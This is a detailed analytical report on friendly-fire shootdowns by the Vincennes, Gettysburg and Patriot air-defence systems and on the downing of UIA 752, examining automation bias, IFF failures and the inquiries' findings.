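### A climb reported as a descent

Flight 655 climbed steadily from take-off until the missile hit it. The ship's radar and the aircraft's own altitude signal agreed on this, and witnesses on another frigate, USS Sides, remembered it climbing too. Several people on Vincennes remembered it coming down:

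| Distance from Vincennes (nautical miles) | Altitude on the ship's tapes (feet) | Altitude that operators remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 or 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling, or 7,800 |
| 8, when the missile hit | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The most influential reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out the aircraft's details whenever there was a gap on an internal voice circuit. He was reportedly yelling by the end. The information that reached Rogers was correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, when the coordinator began to report, wrongly, that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later.

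Fogarty offered two explanations. The coordinator may have read out distances, which were falling, and listeners may have mistaken them for altitudes. Or the coordinator, convinced that an F-14 was attacking, may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". Five psychologists who testified to Congress that October also blamed predictable failures of judgement under stress. Rogers disagreed. Roberts quotes a draft from Rogers's memoir, written by Navy medical staff who had visited the ship. They found it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate displays would all misperceive the data in the same way.

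A third explanation is that someone on Vincennes may have called up the airliner's old track number after it had been reassigned to another aircraft. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while Sides detected it separately and gave it 4131. The ships' linked computers matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 on the data link for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain who reconstructed the events in a 1992 master's thesis, identified that aircraft as an American A-6 attack jet that was descending at the time.

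Fogarty's own timeline contains some of the evidence for this. About two minutes before the launch, one operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, and the display gave that aircraft's speed as 448 knots. Two other crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, whereas the airliner never went much above 385. Fogarty nevertheless concluded that track numbers had not been mixed up, because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. That is true, but two aircraft had used 4474.

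The reused number explains the remembered speeds better than stress does, but it explains the coordinator's reports less well. This is because the coordinator remembered the change to 4131, which happened when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, and Vincennes's computers had dropped the second 4474 by about the time the false reports reached Rogers. Some of the crew may have read the wrong aircraft's details while the coordinator made a separate mistake, or the two errors may have reinforced each other. The official inquiry never reconciled the tapes with the testimony, and the tapes did not preserve what Rogers and the two senior officers beside him had called up on their own consoles.

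Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether the false reports of a descent mattered. Crowe thought they were unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers had announced that he intended to fire well before he heard of any descent, which supports Crowe. But he then held back for almost two minutes and fired within half a minute of hearing of one, which seems to fit Crist's view better.

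### What the crew of USS Sides concluded

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and had the airliner on radar for nearly the whole flight. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned to watching an Iranian patrol plane. The captain reasoned that the aircraft would not pass close to Sides, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, that the aircraft was sending out no radar signals, and that earlier flights had been harmless. The first reason did not apply to Vincennes, which was almost directly in the aircraft's path. The captain could also judge the aircraft harmless without ruling out that it was a fighter.

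One crew member on Sides judged the aircraft to be a civilian flight. Another remembered that the two of them had reported this to the officer in charge of the ship's tactics, but that officer did not remember hearing it. A third described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. The published timeline includes no message telling Vincennes any of this.

People on Sides who had read the radar correctly were connected to Vincennes by data link and radio, but their doubts did not reach Rogers. The data link carried the aircraft's position and altitude but had no field for a judgment that it was harmless. The frigate's crew may have assumed that an Aegis cruiser had better information, especially as Sides had come under Vincennes's tactical control a few minutes earlier, but the investigation report includes no testimony that anyone on Sides kept quiet for that reason.

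### The case for the captain, and against

The official defence rests on what Rogers knew. Fogarty found that the captain had acted prudently on the information available and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. Crowe listed problems that Rogers could not control or discount: the gun battle, an aircraft from a partly military airfield flying straight at the ship, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect a link between the aircraft and the gunboats until somebody disproved it, and that "the proof never came". He put most of the blame on Iran, for starting the fight and for letting an airliner fly into it.

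The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, however. Fogarty acknowledged that Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been the only source of information. Crist criticised the senior air-warfare officer, who sat next to Rogers and passed on petty officers' reports of a descent without glancing at the console to check the altitude. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer said. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, since people trusted each other's mistaken reports over the computer's correct data.

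In 1992, Newsweek's John Barry and Roger Charles, a retired Marine officer, made a harsher case, which Roberts summarises. They described an overeager captain and a panicked crew, reported that other sailors called the ship "Robocruiser", and accused the Navy of a cover-up. They also publicised the fact that Vincennes had been in Iranian territorial waters. Fogarty's report contains that finding, but the Navy had classified it. The rules of engagement allowed a ship to enter those waters only in pursuit of an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. Rogers said the boats had turned towards the American ships.

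The critics were right about where the ship was and how misleading the first public statements were. The Navy had initially said the airliner was descending, gaining speed and outside its corridor. The charge of recklessness is stronger for Rogers's pursuit of the boats than for the shot at the aircraft, because he had permission to fire at 20 miles and waited. Roberts adds that the inquiry never interviewed some important witnesses, including commanders aboard the carrier USS Forrestal, and apparently left out a briefing it had received about the track numbers.

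Defenders and critics both pay little attention to decisions made before that morning. On the way to the Gulf, Rogers had reorganised the air-defence team, giving the main responsibility to the officer at the captain's side. Fogarty found that this officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio and so was less able to assess the aircraft independently. The change left the usual air-defence coordinator as mostly a console operator. The coordinator was inexperienced and had trouble with the firing sequence on 3 July, so a missile operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than twenty times before the system accepted the request.

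The Navy was responsible for other choices. It had sent Vincennes to the Gulf at a few days' notice, so the crew missed two of the usual preparatory exercises. Each ship had a single radio for civilian aviation frequencies, set to the distress channel, and retuning it to reach air traffic control could take more than an hour. Commanders did not send ships the airline timetables until 28 June. According to Fogarty, the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly to work on the open ocean, and its weapons often reacted faster than its sensors could evaluate a target.

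### Gettysburg, December 2024

USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On 21 December 2024 the carrier's aircraft struck targets of the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected. Commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who telephoned superiors to object.

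Shortly before midnight GMT, Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the carrier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The jet's two aviators saw the ship's missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The crew of the second jet switched on their afterburners and watched another missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation.

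In 1988 an IFF reply had appeared where it did not belong, but in 2024 replies were missing, a kind of failure that had also affected Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003. Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently during the deployment. At times it displayed stale signals, left out replies in the newest military mode, or failed to match them with the tracks the ships shared. The investigators said the two jets were tagged "unknown" when they should have been tagged "friendly". The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

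Three other sources might have corrected this, and all of them were impaired:

- Link 16, the data network on which friendly aircraft report their own positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening.
- Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The radar on the E-2D surveillance aircraft overhead was having problems.

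Each fault made the others more dangerous, but the crew could have allowed for them if they had known. The people on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, which The Washington Times (2025) attributes to a shift change that left the new operators uninformed. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, and Breaking Defense (2025) reports a finding that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology. This is a particular kind of automation bias, because the crew assumed that the equipment would have shown any reply, and a missing reply means little if that assumption is wrong.

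The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group it was protecting. It returned about three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the strikes. Not every unit involved had received that night's air defence plan. One strike group official told investigators that two days of sailing together had left no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

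People tried to stop the firing. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed that a track the crew had reported as a cruise missile was showing as friendly. Yet Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The War Zone reports that people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear the calls to cease fire.

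A faster order probably could not have saved the first jet, because the first clear signs of trouble came only after the missile launched. It might have prevented the second launch about a minute later. The people who could veto a launch had about a minute to decide but took five minutes.

### How the Navy judged the second captain

The investigators called Hodges's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". They found that the captain had little awareness of the situation and that the crew could not restore that awareness. They also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025.

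News accounts differ on one phrase in the findings. The War Zone quotes them as calling the decision "neither responsible nor prudent", while Task & Purpose, Breaking Defense and The Washington Times have "reasonable" instead of "responsible". The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not contain the phrase. It attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion across the strike group. More outlets use "reasonable", but The War Zone quotes more of the surrounding passage, so the original wording remains uncertain.

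Either version contrasts with 1988, when Crowe found that Rogers and the senior watch officers had acted reasonably. The findings differ partly because Rogers's superiors asked what people had told the captain, while the 2025 investigators asked what the captain could have known, including whether Hodges could have understood the faults and compensated for them. Rogers would have done worse under the 2025 test, because his ship's computer held the correct altitude and code. Hodges's equipment was in much worse condition. The later inquiry also spread the blame more widely, and Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

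### What the 1988 remedies could have prevented

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF window follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also asked for a label reading "ascending" or "descending" and for displays that separated crucial information from the rest. With these changes, Rogers would probably have seen that the aircraft was climbing, and the crew of the Vincennes would not have attributed the code from the airfield to the airliner.

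They would have done little for the Super Hornets. The jets were approaching the carrier to land, so an accurate altitude display would probably have shown them descending towards the ships, as a missile might. An IFF window that follows the right aircraft does not help when the equipment fails to display the aircraft's reply.

The proposals on procedure were more useful. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm or reject any important report, especially one that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just before the captain fired. On Gettysburg, this check would have failed if the officer had looked again at the same IFF display, but it could have worked if the officer had asked the carrier which of its aircraft were still in the air. Sending a fighter to look is another independent check, though pilots have misidentified aircraft too.

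Fogarty also called for exercises in which some drones imitated airliners flying close to simulated attackers, and for a common method of identifying aircraft in crowded skies. Practice at telling harmless aircraft from hostile ones might have helped in 2024, though the aircraft at risk were now the Navy's own. But a crew that trains well alone can still be unaware of a carrier's routines and flight plans, and no recommendation from 1988 dealt with a cruiser that spent 38 of 45 days away from its group. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist ordered a correction to the local instruction that labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

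The largest gap concerns broken equipment. Because Aegis had worked well in 1988, the inquiry had no reason to ask how operators would learn that a sensor had failed. After the 2024 shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting the IFF fault and other Aegis deficiencies. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. In December 2025 another officer said the software repairs were still in progress, and the Navy had blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a crew coming on watch would now learn that its IFF was unreliable.

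## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot can fire without a human decision if its crew leaves it in automatic mode, whereas on Vincennes and Gettysburg an officer decided to fire before any missile was launched. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. In the same weeks, they fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and apparently destroyed them all.

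### An automatic mode adapted from a nuclear defence

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit at screens. Batteries report to a battalion command centre, which coordinates their fire. An operator must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires on its own unless an operator stops it. In both modes, operators can abort a missile in flight.

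Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, asked an engineer at one of the main contractors where the rules for its automatic mode came from. The engineer said the designers had adapted them from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, its computer would run most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system that would have fought the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where it has many more chances to misidentify something.

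The automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence the computer's choices during an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the mode. The mode stayed in the software because it already existed and might be useful in a war with the Soviet Union. Upgrades from 1988 onwards let Patriot intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to carry out each step themselves, so crews used the automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot hit no friendly aircraft in that war, though Hawley heard anecdotes of close calls, and the Army came to rely on the mode.

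In 1992 Hawley described the dangers of this in an unpublished paper, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's lead technical investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

### False missiles before the invasion

Patriot's job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, though a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. When batteries shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, the system had wrongly shown each aircraft to the crew as a missile.

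Crews had seen such errors for weeks. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that a television team living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait repeatedly saw false missile tracks on the screens, and that friendly aircraft sometimes appeared as ballistic missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the battalion's operations centre and shouted "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told the reporters they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

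An officer in the battalion sent higher command daily reports about the problem. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them. A battery in Jordan had met the same fault before the invasion, but an internal Army review found that nobody had told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests in the early 1990s had already exposed communications problems when air defences tried to tell friend from foe.

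### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a nearby Patriot battery, which was watching for ballistic missiles, detected it. The battery's screen displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew launched a missile, which struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

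The main public record is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The board found that Patriot wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the software's criteria for identifying one were very broad. Programmers had written the criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

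A working IFF reply would have prevented the classification. The board concluded that the Tornado's navigator had not left the equipment off, although early news reports had blamed the crew for doing so. The IFF most likely lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked the aircraft's encrypted reply, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Pilots had a procedure for returning with a failed IFF, but this crew did not know they needed it.

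Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted reply, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would have helped only if the Tornado's fault had not also disabled Mode 1.

The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This left them knowing little about the aircraft around them, and it is probably also why the codes were missing. The board thought a better-informed crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Tornado's pilot followed the return procedures correctly, but the board found that the people who wrote them had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

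Sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The British board says about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, says less than 10 seconds. The board's figure is the better measure of decision time because it had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, whereas Hawley mentions the shorter time only in passing, without explanation. A press report in the AI Incident Database also says that the Tornado was still about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time, when the Patriot missile hit it. That speed would be supersonic, so the minute probably refers to the missile the crew mistook the Tornado for. The board and Hawley could both be right if the crew had about a minute and used less than 10 seconds of it.

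Waiting longer to fire might have saved the aircraft. The board believed the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had mostly practised recognising generic threats and had done little work on spotting false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown because they could not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the software had labelled a missile.

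### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News reported from a Central Command briefing that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Coyle said the pilot "did the right thing".

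By then, aircrews saw Patriot as a danger they had to plan for. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth described pilots who released radar-reflecting chaff, manoeuvred hard and called the radar control planes to get a Patriot to break its lock. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that avoiding the Patriots was one of the main worries of flying over Iraq.

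### The F/A-18, and a safeguard that failed

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a person to check each target before a missile was fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but had units put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a track to engage, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". As a result, the routine command to make a launcher ready amounted to an order to fire if the computer was tracking a missile at the time.

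On 2 April White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Intelligence officers had predicted missile attacks with chemical warheads in that area. The following sequence combines Hawley's account, Riggs's sources in the Army and Central Command's findings as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004):

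1. One battery's system showed an incoming ballistic missile. The crew told the battalion command centre, which also designated the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, showed a missile too. Its screen gave a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself.
3. The matching reports made the operators at all three places more confident that the missile was real.
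4. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode.
5. A launcher became ready, and the system fired two missiles at once.
6. The operators could have called up the track's speed, which would have distinguished an aircraft from a ballistic missile, but the missiles left before anyone had checked it.
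7. As an interceptor approached the predicted position, its own seeker switched on. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker locked onto White's aircraft.

The screens then showed that the target had been destroyed, and the crews celebrated. White was dead.

The Washington Post's report gives a different fourth step, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If so, the standby measure worked as intended, and a person approved a bad shot. But Riggs's sources agree with Hawley that the order concerned the launchers' status, and Hawley's account is more specific. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the reprimand that an Army board had recommended for the tactical director was apparently never issued.

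Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and says that White happened to be in the wrong place. Central Command found that the crews had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Riggs reports that the second F/A-18 also began to appear as a missile on Patriot screens that night, which would be an odd coincidence if the false tracks were unrelated to the aircraft. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not fully reconstruct the event. On either account, the second battery's report only weakly confirmed the first battery's, because both used the same type of radar and software.

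Alpha battery, about 100 miles to the south, received an order to launch at the second F/A-18, but its officers delayed to examine the flight data and held fire. They were farther from the supposed missile and had more time. The next day, the screens of the battery that had killed White showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command centre. Its officers then had authority to fire on their own, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

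### Two and a half million chances

The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four allied countries, or about 60 in all, and 41,000 coalition sorties. If every battery's radar had tracked every sortie once, there would have been:

60 × 41,000 = 2,460,000 chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile

Suppose that one such chance in a million ends with a missile fired at the aircraft. The expected number of shootings in the campaign is then about 2.5, and if the errors are independent, the probability of having none is only about 8%. For an average of one shooting in ten such campaigns, the rate would have to be about one in 25 million. Testing could hardly confirm a rate that low, since it takes about three million trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below even one in a million.

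The total of 2.5 million is an upper bound, because the batteries were spread over eight countries and no radar covered all eight. If a typical sortie passed within range of six batteries, there were about 250,000 chances, and two shootdowns would mean about one per 125,000 chances. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts 54 batteries instead of about 60, which changes little.

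These rates describe only the errors that got past every check. Wrong classifications were far more common. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, and crews, command centres and luck stopped nearly all of them from ending in a launch. The errors were also not really independent, because the same broad criteria applied to every aircraft that descended towards a battery, and interference that produced one false track could easily produce more.

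The 18% fratricide rate among American engagements is closer to what a crew needs to know when the system is about to fire, but it is based on only 11 cases. That is statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2% to about 50%.

### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked for a study of how such incidents had become almost inevitable. He asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry files, interviewed staff and watched crews train. The team traced the shootdowns to decisions that began long before the war.

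Patriot's designers had automated as many functions as they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what remained or whether people could do it. Operational tests showed that the software misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later upgrades, and warnings about it did not reach the training courses or the operating procedures. When tests exposed human errors, officials tended to dismiss them as training problems that could be fixed later, but Hawley found that most were not fixed.

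After the 1991 war, Patriot units adopted a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted mostly of set drills, which crews could do well without learning to judge an ambiguous radar track. The Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and move people on before they became experts. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". In Hawley's view, this culture, training and staffing led to automation bias.

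Hawley's 1992 paper strongly supports this account because it predates the shootdowns by eleven years. The British board also reached similar conclusions about training. But the account is better at explaining why errors were likely than why these particular crews fired. Alpha battery's officers belonged to the same branch of the Army, yet they checked the data. "Trusting the system without question" also describes the training better than the mood in Kuwait, where crews had seen false missiles for weeks. One soldier told Riggs's team about initially wondering whether the first genuine Iraqi missile was real. The crews near Karbala may have believed their screens because the track looked unlike the earlier false ones and several radars appeared to have confirmed it.

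The Defense Science Board put more weight on equipment. It said Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a thorough fix. It also found that the links needed to combine data from Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not exist, so a battery could be "very much alone". More expert soldiers would still have had no IFF reply from the Tornado and no data link, but they might have waited before firing, which by the British board's reasoning could have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

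### What the Army and the Air Force changed

The quickest and most severe change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery now needed specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the danger of this restriction never became apparent. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

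Engineers later replaced the standby measure with a function called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. This achieves what commanders had wanted from standby, but operators can now prepare a launcher without firing it, because firing requires a decision about the target.

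The Army also tried moving the decision to fire out of the battery. It added a Fire Coordination Center, similar to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, to the battalion command post. If trials went well, the staff there would take over the decision from the battery and battalion operators who traditionally shared it. The Army was recognising that two people in a van could no longer run engagements safely. A larger team has more information but needs time to use it, so the trials had to show that it could decide quickly enough.

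In 2006 the Army tested the new centre together with software meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reports that fratricides, dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent". The test crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the trial could not show how well the new arrangement would work with competent crews. An official assessment concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software nevertheless mostly ignored these problems.

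Instructors added training scenarios based on the 2003 incidents and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley regards the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong as perhaps the most important change. But courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved on too soon. According to the 2011 article, the Pentagon's head of operational testing had again found that Patriot required more expertise than the training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

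British recommendations dealt mainly with the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command asked that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. Either measure could have prompted the Tornado's crew to use the procedure for a failed IFF. Neither would have helped White, because Patriot's operators thought they were tracking a ballistic missile, not an aircraft that had failed to identify itself.

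### The nine missiles

Patriot performed well at its main job, intercepting ballistic missiles. Batteries fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, while the Army claims all nine. One interception, on 20 March, protected a camp that held about 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters, according to Riggs. Commanders feared at the time that Iraq might use chemical warheads.

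The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why Patriot had failed to target several other missiles fired at US forces and Kuwait. Some may have been heading outside the defended areas, in which case they were not false negatives. The nine missiles that Patriot did target were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had.

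The three deaths in the two shootdowns count against the way the Army used Patriot, but they do not show that it should have left the system at home, because a single missile landing on a crowded camp could have killed many more people. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles did not depend on treating a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew had time to wait. The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to judge, because a battery that delays to check a track may be destroyed if the missile is real. But checking the track's speed takes little time, and Alpha's officers showed that a crew could do it. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

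### Patriot in the 2026 war with Iran

Patriot may also have injured civilians it was protecting. Before dawn on 9 March 2026, ten days into the US-Israeli war with Iran, an explosion damaged homes in the Mahazza neighbourhood of Bahrain and injured 32 people, including children. US Central Command blamed an Iranian drone. Twelve days later, Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved and said the Patriot had intercepted a drone above the neighbourhood (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026).

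*Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) reached a different conclusion from videos, satellite images and the pattern of damage. It assessed with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated battery had fired the missile, and noted the absence of drone debris. Airwars, which records civilian harm, sets out both accounts, and neither government has accepted the researchers' version. In Bahrain's account, the system identified its target correctly and the danger came from intercepting it over houses. If the researchers are right, the interceptor itself probably caused most of the damage, but that would not show whether the system had misidentified anything.

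The known friendly-fire losses of American jets in that war do not appear to involve Patriot. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was initially suspected of shooting down the three jets, which were lost in Kuwait. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that Central Command preliminarily found that "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft caused the loss of the F-16 on 4 December. The pilot ejected and survived.

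## Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an air defence unit guarding Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left Imam Khomeini International Airport, and killed all 176 people aboard. An operator chose to fire, whereas the Patriot that killed Nathan White fired because a launcher became ready, apparently without anyone deciding to shoot. Iran says most of those killed on flight 752 were Iranian nationals, so they belonged to the public the unit was there to protect, unlike the passengers of Iran Air 655, who were bystanders.

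Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report in March 2021. Three months later, a team of Canadian officials responded in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Both sides had a stake in the findings. The Iranian board belongs to a government ministry, and Canada had lost 55 citizens and was preparing a claim against Iran. The Canadian team had no access to the witnesses or the unit's recorders and relied partly on classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

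### Iran's account

On 3 January, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad. Iran retaliated at about 02:00 on 8 January by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Expecting a counterstrike, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army, placed mobile air defences around Tehran. One was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars, short-range missiles and a crew of three or four. It stood west of the city, near the airport's usual flight paths. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, later said that the defence network had warned its units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night, although the United States fired none.

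According to Iran's investigators, the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54 and failed to realign its direction system with north. From then on, every bearing on the operator's screen was wrong by 105 degrees. The unit stayed on standby until 06:07. The Canadian team, which found no reason to doubt Iran's timings, gives this sequence:

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
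| 06:13:56 | The operator begins analysing a target and classifies it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | The operator reports the target to a coordination centre, which does not receive the message |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires a missile |
| 06:14:56 | The aircraft's voice recorder picks up a sound like a detonation |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

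Hajizadeh said the operator had 10 seconds to decide. By the investigators' timings, the operator waited 20 seconds for an answer and fired 43 seconds after starting to examine the target. Experts told the Canadian team that the operator could probably still have stopped the missile in flight by cutting its radar guidance. Including that flight time, the operator had about a minute to decide. The operator was still under time pressure, because a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second would cross the Tor's whole firing range, 12 to 16 kilometres, in roughly a minute.

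Iran's investigators described a chain of errors and wrote in 2020 that "if each had not arisen, the aircraft would not have been targeted," in a passage quoted by OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations. In their account, the radar tracked a real aircraft without malfunctioning, but its north reference was wrong, so it displayed the aircraft in the wrong direction.

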